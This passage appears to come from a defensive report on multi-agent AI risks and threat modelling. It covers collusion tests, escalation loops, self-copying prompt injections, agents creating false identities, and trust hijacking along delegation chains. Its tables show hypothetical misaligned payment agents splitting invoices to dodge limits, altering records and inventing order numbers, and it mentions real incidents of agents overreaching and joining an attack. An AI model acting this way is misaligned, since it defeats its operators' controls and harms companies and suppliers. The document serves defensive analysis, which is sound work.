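Collusion requires more than a channel, since the agents have to use it to coordinate against the purpose of the system. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, tested for it in cooperative tasks such as sharing out software repairs or transferring patients between hospitals. The agents first discuss the task in several rounds, then each chooses its actions. A formula scores the combined result. If F is that score, a group of agents is Δ-collusive when its choices reduce the score by at least Δ compared with normal operation:

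F(normal choices) − F(the group's choices) ≥ Δ.

In the main test, the researchers gave two agents a private channel without suggesting that they misuse it. Most of the 19 models showed some propensity to collude. But agents that planned collusion in their messages often didn't carry it out. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper", and someone who read only the messages would overestimate the harm.

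The word "collusion" also covers some mild behaviour here. Nakamura and colleagues give an unprompted example in which one agent privately tells another which job it is taking, suggests one that suits the other's skills, and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates". Many managers would call that teamwork, so the messages alone don't establish harmful collusion. A lower score isn't enough alone either, because it could result from incompetence without any agreement between the agents. The experiment shows that models readily use a private channel when they have one, but it is weak evidence that agents will form lasting conspiracies.

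Agents can also act alike without colluding. Yang and colleagues note that agents that share a model, prompt or source of information can reach the same wrong answer, as with the correlated reviewers. Investigators may find it hard to tell this apart from collusion. Security engineers usually assume the worst case, in which all compromised parts of a system work for a single adversary. This is a reasonable starting point for agents that run on the same model, whether or not they are colluding.

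### Agents that press each other on

An escalation loop can start when one agent is told not to finish without success and another keeps being refused. Each failure leads the first agent to demand another attempt, and neither has a reason to end the conversation. In Irregular's research team, the loop ended in an attack on the company's wiki.

A loop can turn a rare action into a likely one. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of taking a forbidden step each time another agent presses it. After k rounds, the chance that it has done so at least once is

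1 − 0.98ᵏ,

which is about 10% after five rounds and 64% after 50. The real chance may rise as the demands become more urgent, or stay at zero if the agent has firmly refused. The agents' instructions matter too. In Irregular's social media experiment, the operator had made the reviewer agent easier to persuade, by telling it to accept posts "without too much critique" because the author was exceptional.

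Irregular didn't test the loop separately, so part of the effect may come from repeated attempts, and the second agent may add little. A program that stops the exchange after five rounds would help in either case.

Rivera and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, provide broader evidence from a simulation in which language models controlled eight countries. All five models tested escalated in some way, even when they started from neutral conditions and had peaceful options. However, those agents represented rivals, whereas the agents in an office are supposed to be on the same side.

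Automated systems without language models have also reacted to each other in damaging ways. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs had contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary market imbalances, though they hadn't caused it.

### Instructions that spread

A hijacked agent can infect others if the text that hijacked it contains an instruction to copy that text into its own messages. This resembles a computer worm, except that it can spread without a flaw in the receiving agents' code, as long as they act on messages from other agents.

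The speed depends on how many other agents read each message. If each affected agent reaches c others and a share p of them act on the text and pass it on, then each one affects on average

R = c × p

others. The instruction spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below. With p = 5%, an agent that writes to ten colleagues has R = 0.5. An agent that writes to a store read by 1,199 others has R ≈ 60, at least until most of them have seen the message. Even with growth as slow as doubling, an instruction that starts with one agent takes only 20 steps to reach a million.

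Experiments support the basic mechanism. In a simulation by Gu and colleagues (2024), as described by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, a single manipulated image spread through up to a million agents in roughly this way. Lee and Tiwari showed that plain text can also copy itself from agent to agent. In a simulated chemistry laboratory, Peigné and colleagues reduced the spread with warnings and a kind of vaccination, but the agents then cooperated less efficiently.

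Most of this evidence comes from attacks that researchers designed, with agents connected in ways that helped the attacks. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of such risks, describes existing safety tests for agents as often too constrained and hard to relate to real deployments. In the 2026 incidents, however, nobody planted the ideas that spread on OpenAI's message board. One agent cited its peers' participation as part of its reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face.

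Removing the original message may not be enough once agents have saved copies of it in their notes or passed its instruction to agents they started. Yang and colleagues find that researchers have studied how to recover from this spread much less than how it happens.

### False and multiplied identities

Many safeguards count participants, for instance by requiring two approvals or accepting a majority vote. They fail if one agent can appear under several names. The method for the Byzantine generals problem needs 3m + 1 participants to tolerate m traitors, so a system of seven can tolerate two. If a single misaligned agent among the seven registers two more names, the system counts nine participants, three of them traitors, but it would need ten to tolerate three.

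The opposite problem occurs when many agents share one name because they use the credentials of a person or an existing service. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say most current deployments work this way. All those agents then share a limit of five attempts per account. An agent that can create names can evade a limit per name by creating more.

False identities also work on people. Psychological studies suggest that people give too much weight to repeated information and often treat related sources as independent. Three agents that make the same claim could therefore persuade an employee who would have doubted one. The agent in AISI's tests tried something similar with its invented identities but failed.

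There is little experimental evidence on how often agents in multi-agent systems create extra identities for themselves. Yang and colleagues report that many studies keep the same agents for a whole run, while real systems may start new ones as they work. A claim such as "safe with up to a third of agents compromised" means little unless the system controls who can join and how new agents inherit trust.

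### Trust passed down a chain

Delegation can go wrong even if every agent's identity is genuine. Suppose an outsider emails the payroll company, asking for salary figures "for the audit". An agent that sorts mail passes this on as an audit request. A planning agent has the payroll agent prepare the figures, then has a mailing agent send them to the address in the request. The mailing agent accepts instructions from the planning agent and has permission to send files, but it has no way to detect that the address came from an outsider.

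Yang and colleagues describe control-flow hijacking, in which text from outside the system passes through honest agents to one with a powerful tool. Each step looks valid to the agent that performs it. The rule that delegation can only narrow permissions doesn't prevent this, because the agent with the tool uses a permission it was meant to have. To catch the attack, the system has to carry the request's origin and purpose along with the request.

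Ordinary rewriting tends to lose such details. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested whether it could still answer questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, with each rewrite losing roughly 6% of what remained. That model is old, and a rewrite in a humorous style is likely to lose more than a careful handover. But when agents summarise for each other, a single summary can drop the words "the sender is unknown".

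Some designs attach a signed record of the user's original request, which no agent can rewrite, but somebody still has to decide whether a later step serves the request's purpose. Yang and colleagues regard two problems as open: keeping that purpose intact when agents rephrase a task, and withdrawing authority after it has spread. They give no overall rate for such failures, so it is unclear how often long chains go wrong in practice.

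### Communication that is useful and harmless

Most messages between agents are probably harmless, such as a report that a file has moved or a test has failed, and many are the reason for having several agents. Safety can also depend on communication. Hammond and colleagues point out that a growing number of proposals for safer AI rely on several agents, for example with one checking another's work. Yang and colleagues add that the same arrangement can raise or lower the risk, depending on the models, their roles and what the operator wants to protect.

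The older theory also supports this objection. A system is secure if its secret and public activity are completely independent, but *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* calls such separation unrealistic in practice and notes that not every interaction between the two is a breach. An operator who forbade all contact between agents would lose useful work, and agents whose task was blocked might look for an unofficial channel, as they did at OpenAI.

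None of this is a reason to let every agent talk to every other. If 1,200 agents work in 30 teams of 40 and can write only to members of their own team, the number of pairs falls to

30 × 40 × 39 = 46,800,

about 3% of the original figure, and each agent can still exchange messages with 39 others. An operator can also restrict what a message contains. The posting agent may need to know the date of the next payday, but it doesn't need a shared folder to find out. If the payroll agent can send it only one date a month, chosen from the coming year, each message carries fewer than nine bits. That is enough to announce a payday but far too little for a salary table.

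## How to write a threat model for a system of agents

A threat model records in one document which agents exist, what they can reach and where they can leave things for one another. An operator must know this before it can limit what agents pass to each other. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats from a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, organizes the work around four questions: what the system is, how it could go wrong, how the operator will respond, and whether that response is good enough.

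Suppose a company pays its suppliers with three agents that run on the same language model. An intake agent reads the invoices that arrive by email and extracts the supplier, the amount and the bank account. A matching agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. A payment agent instructs the bank to pay, and is allowed to make up to 200 payments a day of up to $5,000 each.

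Several published methods help answer the second question, what can go wrong. They were written mostly with human attackers in mind, so it is worth checking whether each one would lead the company to consider the payment agent itself as a possible adversary.

### STRIDE

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed, is a checklist of six kinds of threat. An analyst draws the system as a diagram and goes through the six for each part. None of them requires the adversary to be a person:

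| Category | Meaning | With the payment agent as adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acting under another identity | It pays with a clerk's login that it found |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | It alters a purchase order so that an invoice matches |
| Repudiation | Leaving no proof of who did what | It deletes its own log entries |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong party | It sends suppliers' bank details outside the company |
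| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | It uses up the day's payments, so real invoices have to wait |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining extra permissions | It gives itself the right to approve new suppliers |

An ordinary diagram shows the payment agent as one of the company's own programs, so the analyst has to think of the right-hand column without help. *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE*, by the security firm Bishop Fox, explains that agents are hard to place because an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, and because one part of the system may trust it while another should regard it as potentially malicious. A simple remedy is to draw each agent twice, once as a program the company runs and once as an outside party beyond a trust boundary.

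STRIDE also has no obvious category for permitted actions taken for an unacceptable purpose. If the payment agent uses its own login to pay a real supplier for goods that never arrived, it hasn't spoofed anyone, changed any records or gained any permissions. A seventh category for misuse of granted permissions would cover this more clearly than stretching "tampering" to fit. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) also recommends adding categories to STRIDE. Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point, but says it struggles with autonomous behaviour and ignores interactions between agents.

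### MAESTRO and OWASP's multi-agent guide

Huang's own method, MAESTRO, divides a system of agents into seven layers:

1. foundation models, meaning the language models themselves;
2. data operations, such as databases and document stores;
3. agent frameworks, the software for building and running agents;
4. deployment and infrastructure, the machines and services underneath;
5. evaluation and observability, which covers tests, logs and monitoring;
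6. security and compliance, which cuts across all the other layers;
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, businesses and other agents.

The analyst looks for threats in each layer and then for chains of events that cross several layers. This makes it harder to overlook a shared database or a monitoring tool that an agent could alter.

Huang criticises older methods for neglecting agents whose goals depart from the intended purpose. However, his example is a "corrupted" trading agent that maximises losses, and most of the threats he lists in the seven layers begin with an attacker. He describes agents that evade detection as designed to do so.

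OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies OWASP's catalogue to systems of several agents. A community playbook turns the guide and MAESTRO into a step-by-step method, and its *Case Studies* page summarises the guide's three examples. Some threats in these examples need no attacker. An agent that handles expense claims may treat the same receipt differently on two occasions, apply an outdated policy, or skip a validation step. According to the playbook, the most dangerous chain of errors in that system is one in which the model invents a rule, the document search returns text that seems to support it, and the agent approves the claim.

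These are malfunctions, though, because the agent isn't reacting to a control that blocks it. The playbook's advice still suits an adversarial agent, since it requires preventive controls to operate outside the model and not depend on the model's compliance.

Other pages of the playbook are less suitable. *Templates* has a form for each threat, on which the writer records what the attacker must already have or know. For a misaligned agent, that is the access the operator gave it. *Agentic Risk Factors* treats autonomy as a property that makes existing threats worse rather than a threat in itself. That works for hijacking, but it leaves no obvious place for harm that starts with the agent's own choice of method.

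*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposes filling some of these gaps by adding unsafe delegation, covert coordination that emerges among agents, and "metric overfitting", which is close to reward hacking. OWASP's guide itself still seems to be at version 1.0, from April 2025.

### OWASP's lists of agent threats

*Agentic AI*, now at version 1.1, describes 17 threats (T1 to T17). Only T7, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", explicitly covers agents that develop harmful strategies "without direct malicious input". The T7 scenarios include an agent that traded illegally on inside information.

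OWASP isn't consistent about T7. In a longer description in the same document, T7 occurs when attackers exploit prompt injection or an AI's tendency to bypass constraints. In a worked example about an office assistant, T7 is an attacker's hidden instruction to send out data. In another, about expense claims, an attacker exploits the agent's speed targets. A third example, about home security cameras, fits the original definition better, because the agent approves suspicious access requests to avoid user complaints.

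Some of OWASP's countermeasures are well suited to defending against a hostile agent, such as revoking its privileges, isolating its messages and memory, and watching for a blocked agent that returns under another identity. Others require several agents to agree before a risky action, which is a weak safeguard for the invoice company because its three agents run on the same model and probably make many of the same mistakes.

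The last entry in the shorter *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* is "Rogue Agents". The post introducing the list (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) connects this entry with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines it as agents "drifting or being compromised", and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes "compromised or misaligned agents". The entry therefore includes the agent as a possible adversary, but it groups compromised agents with misaligned ones, and the two need different responses.

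OWASP (2025) published the list in December 2025 as its 2026 edition, and no later edition seems to have appeared. Both lists therefore predate the incidents of summer 2026, but OWASP released a second version of a related guide, *Securing Agentic Applications*, in November 2026.

Anyone who combines these documents should write out the names of the threats, because the numbers don't always match. T16 means inconsistent model behaviour in *Case Studies*, but in *Agentic AI* it means abuse of the protocols that agents use to communicate.

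### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS changes much faster than OWASP's lists. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that it now has monthly releases. They also report that the latest phase of a continuing project with industry, which ended with the April updates, added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

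The 2026.07 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) groups techniques under 16 tactics, or intermediate attacker goals. Most of the tactic descriptions begin with "The adversary is trying to". Agents are among the targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. A company that followed ATLAS literally would protect the payment agent from attackers but not consider what the agent itself might do.

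The catalogue becomes more useful if the analyst reads "the agent" wherever it says "the adversary". Under credential access, for example, MITRE notes that legitimate credentials make intruders harder to detect and can let them create more accounts, as agents did at OpenAI. A few tactics, such as initial access, don't apply because the payment agent is already inside. For each of the others, the company can check whether its agents have the tools to carry it out.

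MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, ATT&CK, now also covers AI. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20, released in October, added techniques that target or use AI. It also added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, a type of attack in which a person still chooses the target.

### What the threat model should contain

None of these methods fully answers the question about the payment agent, so the operator has to add to whichever one it uses.

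A threat model should start with a list of every agent and credential, because nobody can restrict or revoke something they don't know about. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* also calls for an inventory, along with diagrams of trust boundaries and data flows and a record of assumptions. It regards the points where a language model connects to an ordinary program, such as a database, as high-risk and advises marking them. For each agent, the list should include the model it runs on, any helpers it can start, and any keys stored on its machine, including keys it wasn't meant to use. The playbook's *Overview* warns that an agent may have several accounts, keys and tokens, and that the theft of one can affect others that trust it.

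The next step is to list what each agent can do alone, and then what the agents can do together. A permission that looks minor may enable harm when combined with others. The intake agent can't pay anyone, but if it can also create purchase orders, it can produce a false invoice and a purchase order to match.

A threat model needs a separate list of shared services that covers every place where one agent can write and another can read. At OpenAI, this list would have included the package store. An ordinary software inventory would have described it only as a source of packages. The invoice agents may have a similar channel in the comments field of each purchase order.

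The threat model should consider what each agent could do if it were honest, hijacked or misaligned. Even an honest agent can act on false information from another agent. A hijacked agent serves an outsider, so the analyst asks what a thief would do with its access. A misaligned agent is often trying to finish its task, so the analyst asks which controls could get in its way. For example, a thief would target the bank connection, while an agent handling an overdue invoice might target the matching rule that is blocking it.

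Three agents with three cases each give 27 combinations, and 20 agents give about 3.5 billion. The company doesn't have to check them all, because making one more agent hostile never reduces what the hostile agents can do together. The case in which every agent is hostile therefore sets an upper limit on the harm. If the company can accept that limit, it can skip the combinations with fewer hostile agents. If it can't, it adds a control and works through the same case again.

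The operator should also list tasks that may be impossible, since agents have often overreached after something blocked their work. The payment agent can't pay a $5,200 invoice under a $5,000 limit, and the matching agent can't match an invoice that has no purchase order. For each such task, the agent needs something acceptable to do instead, such as adding it to a queue that an employee clears every afternoon.

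Third parties are easy to forget because the operator may lose nothing when an agent harms them. Here they include the suppliers, whose bank details the company holds, and the owner of any outside website the agents can log in to. The threat model should cover what the agents could do to each third party and how the company would warn them.

The threat model should name a person with the authority to stop a run, a deputy, and the signals that require a stop. OpenAI's responders traced the alert of 27 June correctly but advised that the test could continue. For the invoice system, one signal might be an attempted payment to an unknown account. Writing down the effects of a stop also helps, because the person on duty has little reason to hesitate if a one-day pause only means that some suppliers are paid a day late.

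Finally, the threat model should state which change in model capability requires a review. An operator may correctly assume that one model can't find an unknown flaw in the payment software, but its successor might be able to. Next to each such assumption, the operator can write down a result that would overturn it, such as a new model solving a security exercise that the old one failed. The operator should also review the threat model when an agent gets a new tool or permission, and on a fixed date, because models can improve for months before anyone remembers an old decision, as happened with internet access at AISI.

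### Three agents that pay invoices

For the invoice company, the three cases might look like this:

| Agent | Honest | Hijacked | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Misreads an amount | Records an outsider's bank account as a supplier's | Invents a missing order number so that an invoice can proceed |
| Matching | Approves a false invoice that intake passed on as genuine | Approves an invoice because hidden text in it says to | Changes a delivery record that is holding up an invoice |
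| Payment | Pays twice after an unclear error message | Sends money to an outsider's account | Splits a $9,000 invoice into two payments to get under the limit |

The misaligned actions look milder than the hijacked ones, and in practice they may well be. But nothing in the payment agent's permissions keeps it to mild actions. If it is hostile for any reason, it can move

200 × $5,000 = $1,000,000 a day.

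Suppose the company now puts a payment gateway between the agent and the bank. This is a small program that checks every payment, and no agent has permission to change it. The gateway enforces a total of $20,000 a day and a fixed list of payees, each with one bank account. The two controls do different things:

| Enforced outside the agent | Most it can move in a day | Where the money can go |
|---|---|---|
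| Neither | $1,000,000 | Any account |
| Daily cap | $20,000 | Any account |
| Fixed payees | $1,000,000 | Listed suppliers |
| Both | $20,000 | Listed suppliers |

The cap reduces the largest possible daily loss by 98%. The list keeps the money away from strangers and makes it easier to recover, but it doesn't reduce the amount that can be lost.

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, prove what a gateway like this can guarantee. Their example is an agent that tests a client's website for security flaws. The operator writes a contract that sets out the permitted targets, the allowed and forbidden actions, a budget, and where findings may go. A monitor checks each action against the contract and everything that has already happened, and blocks any action that doesn't comply. For the payment agent, the main checks on a new payment would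 be

payee ∈ list

amount + total already paid today ≤ $20,000.

If the monitor checks every action before it takes effect, the actions that go through always satisfy the contract. The proof assumes nothing about the model's behaviour, so it covers agents that are hijacked, contain a backdoor or only pretend to be aligned. David and colleagues checked the central theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. However, the checked version counts a total over the whole run, so a cap that resets each day would need an extension.

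The guarantee excludes covert channels, the contents of permitted messages, badly written rules and anything that bypasses the monitor. These exclusions correspond to gaps in the invoice system.

A cap that is too narrow is a badly written rule. If the company sets it for each agent or login, an agent that can start helpers or create accounts can multiply it, so the cap has to apply to the bank account as a whole. It also limits the loss per day, and the total depends on how soon somebody notices:

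$20,000 × 1 day = $20,000

$20,000 × 21 working days = $420,000.

A company that checks its payments only once a month could therefore lose more than 20 times the daily cap. An independent program that compares payments with purchase orders every evening would help, as long as it uses copies of the orders that the agents can't alter.

With a payee list, part of the risk lies with whoever can change the list. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker hijacks an AI office assistant and has it replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the user, trusting the assistant, sends the money. The list prevents this unless a clerk updates it because the agent said to. Before changing an account number, the clerk should confirm the change by calling the supplier on a phone number that was already on file and that no agent can edit.

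A hostile agent can also do harm within both limits. It can pay listed suppliers for goods that never arrived, and a dishonest supplier might keep the money. The cap also gives it a new way to delay urgent payments, because the agent can spend the day's $20,000 on invoices that aren't due for weeks. If the agent writes the payment reference, it can send text to a supplier through the bank, so the gateway should fill in the invoice number instead.

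Neither control protects the data that the intake agent reads, and neither helps if an agent finds another route to the bank, such as a clerk's saved login. But the company can test the gateway without a language model by sending a payment to an unlisted account, or several payments that add up to $20,001, and seeing whether the gateway refuses them.

### Ranking threats without knowing how likely they are

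Most methods rank threats by likelihood and impact. Huang does so, and the playbook's threat form has a field for each. This works reasonably well for the honest case, because the company can count mistakes. Suppose the company pays 40 invoices a day over 250 working days, or 10,000 a year, averaging $300 each. If the agent pays 0.5% of them twice, the company overpays $15,000 a year before any refunds.

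Nobody has comparable figures for misaligned behaviour in this company's system. Published rates of overreach measure different things and range from under 0.01% of outputs to well over half of the runs in which something went wrong. If the chance of a serious violation is between one in a million and one in a thousand per invoice, the company should expect between 0.01 and 10 violations a year. Multiplying a range this wide by the size of the loss doesn't produce a useful ranking.

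It is easier to ask how likely the behaviour would have to be for a control to be worth its cost. Suppose the cap costs $10,000 a year in staff time and late payments. Let p be the chance that, on one day in the year, the agent moves as much money as it can. If somebody stops it after that day and the company recovers nothing, the cap is worthwhile when

p × ($1,000,000 − $20,000) > $10,000,

so p has to be above about 1%. Spread over 10,000 invoices, that is about one in a million per invoice.

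Testing couldn't show that the risk is below this threshold. After 3,000 tests without a violation, the company could be fairly confident only that the rate is below one in a thousand, and that limit is still a thousand times the threshold. But an agent that is only trying to finish its work will rarely move $1,000,000, so the true chance may be far below one in a million.

The company can decide on the cap without settling how likely misalignment is. A hijacked agent could cause the same loss, and thieves have an obvious reason to hijack one. A dishonest clerk or a bug might also be enough to justify the cap. The likelihood of misalignment matters mainly for measures that do little against other threats, such as giving the matching agent a different model from the payment agent so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. Deciding on the other measures first leaves far fewer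 to debate.

The company can rank the remaining threats by the largest loss the agent could cause before somebody stops it, and then by whether anyone could undo that loss. A deleted backup would rank above an overpayment of the same value to a supplier who will probably return the money. Almost any agent with broad access can cause a disaster if the analyst imagines a long enough chain of events, so a chain should count only if each step uses an identifiable permission, flaw or channel.

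The strength of the evidence can help decide close cases. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity grade for each technique in ATLAS. From lowest to highest, the grades are "feasible", for techniques that have worked in research, "demonstrated", and "realized", for techniques used in real attacks. Blackmail by agents would be "feasible" because it has happened only in simulations. The use of a stray credential would be "realized" because of the events at OpenAI and PocketOS.

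These grades show what has happened but not how often. They also rank new threats lowest, although a more capable model may soon make one of them practical. A threat with a low grade but a very large possible loss should therefore stay on the list, with a note of what would raise its grade.

### What the method costs

Many companies don't write a threat model for their agents. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, say that agents are already running in live systems without threat models in use for them. They don't think ignorance is the cause, since methods exist, and they propose automating MAESTRO as part of companies' software release process.

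Having a language model draft the threat model would save time, but it may overlook the same attack routes as agents that run on the same model, or fail to mention them. A person or a different model should at least check the assumptions and the list of shared services. The agents also should not be able to read the finished document, because an agent that knows which signals would get it stopped can avoid them.

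The effort put into a threat model should depend on what the agents can do. The playbook's *Overview* calls MAESTRO "likely overkill" for a language model that has no tools, memory or autonomy. For small systems, *Quick Reference* has a checklist for a "minimum viable threat model" that is meant to take about half an hour. But the same page lists misalignment only under the model and compliance layers, so someone in a hurry could miss it in the layers that contain the tools and the machines. A threat model for the three invoice agents might take two people a day or two. One for a system of 50 agents would take much longer, mostly because somebody has to find all the credentials and shared services.

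The controls also make the agents less useful, and how much depends on the business. The invoice company normally pays 40 × $300 = $12,000 a day, so the $20,000 cap rarely interferes. If the total exceeds the cap on one day in ten and an employee needs 20 minutes to approve the rest, the approvals take about eight hours a year. Checking five new suppliers a month at 15 minutes each takes another 15 hours.

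A larger company that pays out $400,000 on a normal day couldn't use this cap, because it would hold back 95% of the money. Its cap would have to be nearer $500,000, which would only halve the largest possible loss. It would have to rely more on the payee list and on checking payments before the money leaves. It might also divide the work among several accounts with separate caps, though that helps only if no agent can use more than one of them.
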